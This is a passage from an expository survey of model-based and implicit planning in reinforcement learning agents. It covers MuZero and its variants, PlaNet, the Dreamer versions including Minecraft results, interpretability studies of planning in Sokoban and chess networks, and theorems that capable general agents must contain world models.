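The prior makes these errors less harmful. He and colleagues replaced the learned priors with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network with random rollouts in the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. Priors from the trained policy had kept the search close to actions the agent had often taken, where the model was more accurate. In AlphaZero the prior mainly saves time, since the rules are correct everywhere, but MuZero also needs it to keep the search away from parts of the model that are wrong. Although the tasks were small, the results suggest that MuZero's search is much better at refining what the agent already does than at finding a radically different plan.

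### MuZero's scores

In chess, shogi and Go, MuZero reached AlphaZero's level when both programs ran 800 simulations per move. In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger, despite using a smaller network at each position in the tree.

Schrittwieser and colleagues scored each of the 57 Atari games on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. MuZero ran 50 simulations per search. The main comparisons from 2019 were as follows.

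| Agent | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (model-free) | 37.5 billion | 1921% | 4025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2041% | 4999% |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2169% |

MuZero's median score was modestly higher than R2D2's, though MuZero used about half as much play and beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) matched MuZero's Atari performance with *Muesli*, an agent that acts directly from its policy network, without a deep search. MuZero's median score alone is therefore not evidence that an agent has to search to play Atari well.

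Although MuZero's median score was twenty times the human score, it did worse than the human testers in six games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a room full of hazards before earning any points. MuZero probably failed there because its model learns about rewards only from those the agent has already received. If the agent never reaches the first reward, the model has no reward to learn from, and searching longer doesn't help.

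The Reanalyze version of MuZero makes better use of limited experience by going back to old games and repeating the search at past moments with the latest network. The agent's moves in those games don't change, but the new search usually gives a better policy to learn from than the original. Schrittwieser and colleagues used these new policies as targets in 80% of training updates, and trained on each stored position about twenty times as often as in the standard version. With 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play, Reanalyze scored 731%, well ahead of the model-free agents given the same amount of play.

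### What the successors changed

The original MuZero had to consider every possible action, assumed that each action had one definite result, and needed a fair number of simulations and a great deal of experience. Later versions each removed one of these limits.

A search can easily list every action in Go, which has 362 possible moves including passing. This is impractical for a simulated human body with 56 separate controls, because even three settings per control would give more than 10^26 combinations. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from its policy and searches only those. The search then has to correct for the sampling, because likely actions already have a better chance of being drawn, and giving them a high prior as well would count the same preference twice.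 When the program samples straight from its policy, the correction makes each action's prior proportional to the number of times it was drawn.

Sampling reduced performance surprisingly little. In Go, considering 50 moves at each position worked nearly as well as considering all 362. On movement tasks with the 56-control body, Sampled MuZero beat earlier published results with less than a tenth of the experience. It did less well when the tests added complications like delays and missing information. In the hardest version, it and the other agents in the comparison scored close to zero at controlling a simulated humanoid.

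MuZero's dynamics function gives only one next state for each action, so it is poorly suited to games with dice. Stochastic MuZero addresses this by branching over chance events as well as actions during search. *SkyNet* (2026), a paper on planning in card games, lists handling chance events and card draws as its contribution.

Gumbel MuZero addresses a flaw in learning from very short searches, which can make the policy worse. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, and prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The network's policy picks the good move a fifth of the time, so its expected value is 0.2. With the selection score above, two simulations would try only the first two moves. Training on those visit counts would push the policy towards moves worth nothing and lower its expected value.

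Their solution changes both the search and the training target. At the root, the program randomly samples a set of candidate moves, favoring likelier ones. It splits its simulations among them in rounds and drops the weaker half after each round. The training target uses the moves' values instead of visit counts. It raises the probability of moves that turned out better than the position's average value and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, counting each untried move as average. In the example, both tried moves are worth less than the average of 0.2, so they lose probability and the third move gains it without being visited. Danihelka and colleagues prove that this method improves the policy or leaves it no worse if the values are correct.

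On a 9×9 Go board, standard MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On the full-size board with 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero, so its advantage was greatest when computing time was limited.

EfficientZero is designed to learn from less experience than MuZero. The usual test is Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. This is about two hours of human play, as *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) notes, and a 50,000th of the frames that MuZero used in its largest runs. A model learns little from rewards alone in that time, so EfficientZero also trains its model to predict a hidden state that matches the one computed from the next real observation. This partly departs from pure value equivalence. With plenty of data, the model can learn what matters without this extra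 training, but with two hours of play it learns faster if it has to predict more of what happens.

EfficientZero V2 extended the approach to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a joint, and improved its planning and value estimates, according to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still named it the best performer on Atari 100k. EfficientZero V2 runs a tree search before every action.

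### The line in 2025 and 2026

AlphaZero's design is now standard for games in which both players can see everything, and *Minibal* calls it a "dominant template" for superhuman play in them. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents MuZero as the prime example of a learned world model built for planning. Much of the recent research improves individual parts of these systems. For example, *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* is about getting a better policy from a short search, and *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* gives EfficientZero V2 a hidden state organised around separate objects.

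Hidden information remains a harder problem. In most card games, players must choose without knowing what the others hold, so the search has no single known position to start from. *SkyNet* observes that the MuZero variants Stochastic MuZero, Gumbel MuZero and Reanalyze do not address this problem, and proposes planning with explicit beliefs about what the agent can't see.

Researchers are also moving away from training a new network for every game. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) introduces ScaleZero, which trains a single model on many tasks at once and uses Monte Carlo tree search within that model. Its experiments cover Atari games, continuous control and text adventures. What a shared network learns in one task could help it with another. But ScaleZero trains on the tasks it plays, so success at them is not yet evidence that it could plan in a domain it had never trained on.

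## How do agents learn inside a model they have built themselves?

MuZero's model predicts only what its tree search needs. A second family of agents learns to predict compressed versions of future observations. Some of these agents use the predictions to plan before each action, and PlaNet is the standard example. Others train a policy on experience simulated by the model, then use that policy to act. The standard example is Dreamer, PlaNet's successor.

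### PlaNet: planning by sampling action sequences

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged body walk. The agent saw only small camera images. Its actions were continuous quantities, such as how hard to push, so it could not list every option as a Go program does. Instead, it goes through the following loop before each action:

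1. Encode: it compresses the images and actions so far into a state, a short list of numbers.
2. Propose: it draws 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions from a bell curve centred on zero.
3. Predict: it runs each sequence through its model and adds up the predicted rewards.
4. Refine: it keeps the best 100 sequences, fits a new bell curve to them and draws another 1,000. It does this for ten rounds in all.
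5. Act: it executes the first action at the centre of the final curve, discards the rest of the plan, looks at the new image and starts again.

This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. If most of the best 100 sequences begin with a hard push to the left, the next round's sequences will start with something similar. Each decision takes 120,000 imagined steps, which is feasible because the model predicts each compressed state from the last without generating images. A version without this refinement, which picked the best of 1,000 random sequences, did worse on all six tasks.

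PlaNet plans 12 actions ahead and has no policy network or value function, so it ignores any reward that would come later. It repeats each action two to eight times so that the plan covers more time.

After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet came within about 5% of D4PG, a strong model-free agent trained for 100,000 episodes, on three of the tasks. It beat D4PG by 26% at making a simulated cheetah run and was clearly behind on the other two tasks. Hafner and colleagues also gave the same planner the true simulator in place of the learned model. On the cheetah task it scored 656, against PlaNet's 662, so errors in the learned model did not lower PlaNet's score there. On a task that involved spinning an object with a finger, the planner scored 825 even with the true simulator, while D4PG scored 985, so a better model could not have closed the gap. The planner's short horizon is one likely cause, and Hafner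 and colleagues suggested adding a value function to estimate the rewards beyond it.

### Dreamer: practising in the model

Dreamer has such a value function, and it plans during training rather than when it acts. The idea goes back to Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes how Dyna combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop.

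Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Like PlaNet, it uses a recurrent state-space model, which splits the agent's state into two parts:

- h is a memory. The model computes it from the previous state and action, with no randomness.
- z summarises what the memory can't settle. In real play, an encoder network computes z from h and the latest image. In imagination there is no image, so the model draws a plausible z using h alone.

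Suppose an agent opens a door. Its memory h records that it was in a corridor and turned the handle, and a random part, z, describes what is behind the door. Imagining the same action several times can therefore produce different rooms. In PlaNet's experiments both parts were important, and the agent failed to learn at all without z.

Other networks use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the image. Training also pulls the model's prediction of z towards the encoder's z, and more weakly pulls the encoder towards producing a z that is easy to predict. If these pulls were too strong, the encoder could make z predictable by recording nothing about the image, so DreamerV3 switches them off once the mismatch is small.

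To practise, Dreamer starts from a state in its past experience. A policy network, the actor, chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the two alternate for about 15 steps. A value network, the critic, estimates the future reward from each state along the way. Dreamer then works backwards from the end of the rollout and calculates a target for each step, called the λ-return:

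Rₜ = rₜ + γ cₜ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward for step t, γ is the discount, and vₜ₊₁ is the critic's value for the state that the step leads to. The number cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At the end of the rollout, R is simply the critic's value for the last state. (This is the usual textbook form. Hafner and colleagues print vₜ where it has vₜ₊₁.)

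The setting λ determines how much the target relies on the critic. With λ = 0, the target combines one predicted reward with the critic's estimate of the rewards after it. With λ = 1, it uses every predicted reward in the rollout, and the critic estimates only the rewards after the rollout ends. DreamerV3 uses λ = 0.95.

Take a three-step rollout with predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 5. The critic values the three states it reaches at 2, 3 and 4. With a discount of 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the targets are:

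- R₃ = 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6
- R₂ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 8.6) = 7.49
- R₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 7.49) = 6.49

With λ = 0, R₁ would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because the critic has not yet learned that a reward of 5 comes later. If the critic's estimate for the starting state was 4, then the rollout's return of 6.49 is 2.49 higher than expected. Training moves the critic's estimate towards 6.49 and makes the actor more likely to choose the same first action.

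The critic also lets Dreamer account for rewards beyond the end of a rollout. DreamerV3's rollouts are no longer than about 15 steps, but its discount is 0.997, so rewards hundreds of steps away still affect the critic's value estimates.

### One set of settings for 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes, simulated robots and Minecraft. They used the same settings for every task and trained each agent on a single graphics processor. DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised algorithms on most of the benchmarks. On the 57 Atari games, it outperformed MuZero with a fraction of the computing power. EfficientZero, which uses tree search, still had the highest score on the two-hour Atari 100k test.

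*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists the scores for each game. In Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV3 scored 1,852, compared with MuZero's zero, but this was far below the human score of 4,753.

These results are good evidence that the method transfers, because nobody had to redesign it for each domain. But much of the redesign came earlier. The first Dreamer handled only continuous control, the second added Atari, and the third needed techniques for handling very different kinds of rewards and images. The results are not evidence that a skill transfers, since each task had a newly trained agent. All eight domains were simulations with a reward the computer could calculate.

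### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is the hardest of these domains. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect or make a series of items, starting with logs and planks and progressing through a stone pickaxe to an iron one, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes.

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. It found at least one diamond in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, and each run took about nine days on one GPU. None of the model-free algorithms Hafner and colleagues ran for comparison found any. VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, had found diamonds, but it needed human recordings and 720 GPUs running for nine days.

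At the end of training, however, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, as Hafner and colleagues report in the earlier paper. They had also simplified the game. The agent could craft an item with a single action instead of clicking through menus, and it received its inventory as a list of numbers. They made blocks break faster than usual because a policy that chooses actions partly at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps. The agent also got a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items leading up to the diamond, which guided it through much of the sequence.

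### Dreamer 4: learning from recorded play

An agent can't safely spend 1,400 hours learning by trial and error on a robot or in a hospital. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained Dreamer 4 entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent never acted in the real game until they tested it.

Dreamer 4 trained in three phases. It first learned to predict the recorded video, given the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to copy those actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. In the last phase, it practised inside its model, which no longer changed.

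In this design, an actor can learn to exploit faults in the model, and there is no real experience to correct it. Dreamer 4 reduces this risk by penalising the actor for moving far from the behaviour it copied from people. MuZero's prior has a similar effect. Hafner and colleagues also hid the current task from the part of the network that predicts the future, since it might otherwise have predicted a diamond just because the task was to find one.

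| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
| Hardware | One GPU for nine days | 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips |
| Input | 64×64 images and an inventory list | 360×640 images |
| Crafting | One action per item | Mouse and keyboard, through the game's menus |
| Guidance | Rewards for 12 items | A scripted list of 25 subtasks |
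| Episode length | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The set-ups differ too much for the two success rates to be directly comparable, so it is more useful to compare Dreamer 4 before and after it practised in its model. Across 1,000 test episodes, practice raised its success rate from 16.9% to 29% for iron pickaxes and from zero to 0.7% for diamonds, and cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to just over 13. It made almost no difference to stone pickaxes, which the agent already obtained about 90% of the time by imitation. Planning in the background therefore helped most where imitation was weakest. The diamond figure amounts to only seven episodes, so the improvement with iron pickaxes is stronger evidence.

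During the test, a program told Dreamer 4 which subtask to work on: mine ten logs, craft twenty planks, make a crafting table, and so on up to the diamond. The agent had to work out how to complete each subtask in an unfamiliar world, but people had supplied the overall plan, so the result doesn't show that the agent can devise one itself. Hafner and colleagues list discovering such intermediate goals automatically as future work.

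A person also tested the model by playing inside it, and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Hafner and colleagues also tested how much the model can learn from video without any record of the players' actions. They supplied both video and actions for Minecraft's ordinary world, but only video for its two other worlds, which look very different. The model still achieved 76% or 80%, depending on the measure, of the gain in accuracy that came from having all the actions. This shows that the model's predictions can transfer, but the experiment did not test whether an agent could play in those worlds.

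### Planning towards a picture

PlaNet and Dreamer need a reward to learn from, while another group of models uses an image of the goal instead. An encoder turns the current image and the goal image into lists of numbers, called features. A planner then searches for actions that the model predicts will bring the current features close to those of the goal.

These models usually predict future features without reconstructing an image. Yann LeCun, the researcher most associated with this approach, argues that predicting pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant visual detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that models should not aim for perfect pixels, but defends reconstruction as a way to find out what information the compressed version has lost.

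Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC applies this kind of planning to robots. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites the underlying V-JEPA 2 model as a demonstration that large-scale pretraining on unlabelled data can produce a simulator for planning robot actions. This kind of planning appeals to roboticists because a photograph of the finished arrangement can replace a hand-written reward, although a photograph can only specify visible goals.

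Gan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ActSWM*, tried the approach in Minecraft and found that a model can predict the future well while ignoring the agent's actions, because recent images alone often show what is about to happen. Such a model is almost useless to a planner, which has to choose between actions. The team measured how similar an existing model's predicted features were to the real ones after 32 steps. The similarity was 0.972 out of 1 with the player's real actions and 0.970 when those actions were replaced by doing nothing.

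ActSWM's training penalises the model when its predictions for the real actions and for doing nothing are too alike. It also requires that a fixed network can identify the action behind each change in the features. The two similarities became 0.923 and 0.163. Some of that gap is expected, since the model was trained directly to produce it, so success in the game is a better test. Gan and colleagues gave both models the same planner, which works much like PlaNet's, and 20 attempts at each task.

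| Task | Existing model | ActSWM |
|---|---|---|
| Place a torch | 19 | 20 |
| Mine a stone block | 10 | 19 |
| Build a pillar | 11 | 17 |

The model became slightly less accurate but much more useful for planning. However, the planner had a lot of help. Its goal was a series of frames from a recording of the task, so it was following a demonstrated route. It also chose from a short list of actions designed for each task. For the pillar, one option combined looking down, jumping and placing a block. The experiment is good evidence that a planner's model has to respond to actions, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent could find its own way to a distant goal.

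### How this differs from tree search

| System | What its model learns to predict | How it uses the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Rewards, values and the search's own policy | Searches before each action and trains a policy on the results |
| PlaNet | Images and rewards | Searches before each action |
| Dreamer | Images, rewards and the end of the episode | Trains a policy |
| ActSWM | Features of future images | Searches before each action |

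MuZero's model is trained only for value equivalence, while Dreamer's has to keep enough detail to reconstruct the images it receives. Hafner and colleagues found on 14 tasks that DreamerV3 depended mainly on what it learned from this reconstruction, and much less on what it learned from predicting rewards and values. The agent can learn from images at every step, even when rewards are rare. A more detailed model could also be more useful when the goal changes, since it might need only a new reward predictor.

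Ngo and colleagues point out that if an agent's learned reward model is biased, improving the agent's predictions of what will happen could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

The searches also differ. A tree search can branch to plan a different action for each possible outcome, whereas PlaNet compares fixed sequences of actions and replans at every step to deal with surprises. But PlaNet's search handles continuous actions easily.

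Dreamer does background planning: it trains its actor on trajectories simulated by its learned model. Once trained, the actor chooses each action without looking ahead. PlaNet instead uses its model to plan before each action, so when rewards change, it can adapt as soon as its reward predictor does, while Dreamer's actor also needs more training.

PlaNet meets Ngo and colleagues' definition of planning because it chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. Dreamer's actor would meet it only if its network had learned to make such predictions internally. That is possible, because the actor's input is the model's learned state, which is trained to be useful for predicting the future. But good play in Minecraft alone can't show whether the actor has learned to do this.

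## Can agents learn to plan without being given a planner?

Researchers have looked for implicit planning, the kind that no designer built in, mainly in networks that play Sokoban and chess.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid, pushing boxes onto marked targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable while the player still has many moves left.

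Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC on computer-generated levels with four boxes. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box pushed onto a target, and lost 0.01 points for each step. The training was model-free, and nothing in the network's design resembled a search tree.

DRC's memory, however, has the same layout as the board, with a short list of numbers for each square. Each of the network's three layers updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move and keeps its memory from one move to the next. The design therefore suits calculations that spread across a board in small repeated steps, although the designers didn't specify any such calculation.

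DRC beat networks that had planning built into their structure:

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
| I2A (imagines rollouts with a model) | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (memory without the board layout) | 5% | 74% |
| VIN (built around a planning calculation) | 12% | 56% |

The networks earned these scores on levels they had not trained on. DRC also showed the other signs of planning that Guez and colleagues proposed. When it trained on 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one pass. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC's performance fell by 3.5%, while I2A's had fallen by 34% in an earlier test.

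To test the effect of thinking time, the team made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, as one would expect if the agent had learned to solve the medium levels without extra time.

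This is good behavioural evidence of planning, but a gain of 5% is modest, and a set of learned rules of thumb might also need a few passes to settle on an answer. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell whether it was planning or using such rules.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent and examined it with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something using little more than a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. Because the probe does so little computation, if it predicts accurately, the network has probably already computed the answer.

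For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, but it did far better than a probe given the same part of the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

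As the example of the program that prints even numbers showed, being able to read an agent's future moves from its network doesn't prove that it plans. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the arrows to see whether the agent's behaviour would change. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same place, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity on squares along the short route, and the pattern for an arrow at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength produced these detours in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

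When the agent stood still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more and more accurately, so the extra time was improving the plan. In some levels, the agent first planned a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was impossible.

These experiments provide strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it also evaluates them, as Bush and colleagues' definition requires, is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples like the abandoned direct route.

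### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled much of this gap by working out what the connections in a DRC network do. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. In 59 of them, which the team calls path channels, the numbers represent future movement. For instance, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right.

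The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It marks a first step beside each box and a last step beside each target.
2. On each pass, it extends these marks by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so routes tend to turn only when they have to.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a route from passing through them.
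4. If a route runs into an obstacle, the connections that extended it also carry the negative number back along it. This erases the last few steps and gives another route a chance to form.
5. Where two routes for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

When a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down, both routes appear on the first pass at nearly the same strength. The slightly stronger one then suppresses the other within about two moves. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

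Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan by erasing what those channels had stored from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by only 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels instead, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 path channels chosen at random. Four other networks trained from different starting points had the same kinds of channels and connections.

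The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after the researchers manually made its route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong.

Model-free training produced this planning procedure. The network's connections also contain part of a model, since they encode where a box will be after each push. But the procedure is very specialised. It represents a plan as a trail of arrows on a map, which works because a Sokoban plan is a set of routes and the network's memory is laid out like the board. This representation would be of little use for planning a chess attack or a factory schedule.

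Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning by a DRC agent in Mini PacMan and by a ResNet in Sokoban, so the result doesn't depend on one game or one type of network. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Grandmaster chess without search

A network can play chess very well without a tree search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish to score every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these 15.3 billion scores. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best.

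Against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, it reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three quarters of the available points.) It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. A tournament between programs, which used a separate rating scale, separated them more clearly:

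| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero (value network) | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (value network) | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, as used to score the training data | – | 2711 |

Memorisation can't explain the transformer's results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. But it may have handled new positions by recognising very general patterns that indicate a winning move, without working through what follows. Stockfish, a search engine, had already done the looking ahead when it produced the training scores, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing time. The network learned to approximate those scores, and still finished 412 points below Stockfish.

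One of its weaknesses looks like the lack of a plan. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves get the top score, and the network has no memory of the line it was following a move earlier. It could switch between ways of winning without completing any of them, and sometimes drew or even lost as a result. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the best five all had a winning chance above 99%, so the program had some help from search in games it was already winning.

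### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Ruoss and colleagues judged their network by its play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal workings of a network of similar strength, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, without its usual tree search. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve them.

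In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, its internal activity for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook moves there later.

To test this, the team used activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, where the winning move was no longer as good. They then copied the activity for a single square from the second run into the first. If this made the right move much less likely, that square's activity had carried information the network needed.

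The square of the player's *next* move, after the first, was unusually important. Patching it in one of the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's square and the altered one, had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. This link depends on one of about 1.5 million similar numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability the network gives the correct move from 50% to 18%. A probe could also predict the move the player would make after the current one with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe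 on an untrained network.

The network therefore doesn't rely only on patterns in the current position. But the study followed just one line of play in each puzzle, so it didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. The puzzles were also unusually tactical, and the results were strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved.

Jenner and colleagues note in an appendix that the Leela network learned by imitating the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network. It is therefore evidence that a network can learn look-ahead from a planner. The Sokoban agents had no planner to imitate, so they are better evidence that reward alone can produce planning.

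In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) disrupted the squares involved in one good line in a set of 609 puzzles. This often made the network choose another good line, which suggests that it had considered both. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the player's third and fourth moves, counting the current one as the first. The signal for the fourth was weak, and the strength of the effects varied greatly with the type of position.

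Even when the network finds a winning line, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first in an intermediate layer, but another move ranked first in the final output. Look-ahead was still present in these puzzles, and patching and probing gave results similar to those in puzzles the network solved, though some effects were smaller.

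The final layers seem to favour safe play. About 87% of these "forgotten" puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted its activity to weaken the preference for safety, it found the right move in 71.7% of them. Look-ahead is therefore only one influence on the network's moves, and a preference for safety that helps in most games can override a correct calculation.

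### Does a capable agent have to contain a model?

Studies like these can show that a particular network plans, but not that others will. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained.

The agent in the theorem takes a goal as an instruction and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90% of the best possible agent's chance.

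Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that an outsider can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent has to push it 100 times and can win in either of two ways:

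- start with action A, and have the door open at most k times
- start with action B, and have the door open more than k times

The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only pick the better bet, and we can tell which one it picked from its first action. If k is 29, the chances of winning are about 46% with A and 54% with B. If k is 30, they are about 55% and 45%. A perfect agent therefore switches from B to A when k reaches 30, and from that switch we can infer that the door opens about 30 times in 100.

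An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse bet gives only 86% of the best chance at 29 and 82% at 30, both below the 90% the agent must achieve. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

Each push counts as two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The initial action adds one more, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. For the sticky door, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.05 if δ is 0.1, and at most 0.15 even if δ is 0.9. An agent that handles very long goals must therefore contain a lot of information about its environment, even if it often fails.

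Richens and colleagues also prove that this doesn't hold for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can act perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely, so its choices needn't reveal any of the probabilities.

### How far the theorem reaches

Some of the theorem's assumptions rule out the games in this section. One is that the agent can get from any state to any other, which lets it return to the door as often as it needs to. In Sokoban, a box in a corner can't come out, and in chess, a captured piece doesn't return during the game. The theorem also requires competence at many goals, whereas the Sokoban agents pursue one fixed goal.

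The required goals are also unusual. They include bets on things like how often a door will open, and an agent that reliably chooses the better bet has more or less shown that it knows the probability. Few people would test a household robot this way, and a robot could be useful while being bad at such bets. The theorem is therefore much less informative about agents that are good at a long list of ordinary chores than about agents that can handle almost any instruction.

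In one experiment, Richens and colleagues relaxed the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed some goals completely but did well on average. This suggests that the result holds under weaker conditions than the formal ones, at least in an environment this small.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other assumptions: that the agent sees the full state of its environment, and that it never acts at random. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each of the original bets combines a vast number of possible sequences, because the door's successes can come in any order, while the new goals combine only two.

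Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half for agents that act at random. The sticky door shows why. The chances of winning the two bets add up to 100%, so an agent that chooses by tossing a coin wins half the time. That is always at least half the best possible chance, even though the agent's choices reveal nothing about the door.

Even where the theorem applies, the model can be poor on rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 tries, the formula for a perfect agent at depth 201 allows an error of about 0.003, which is three times the true probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem even if its model contained almost no information about the accidents that matter most.

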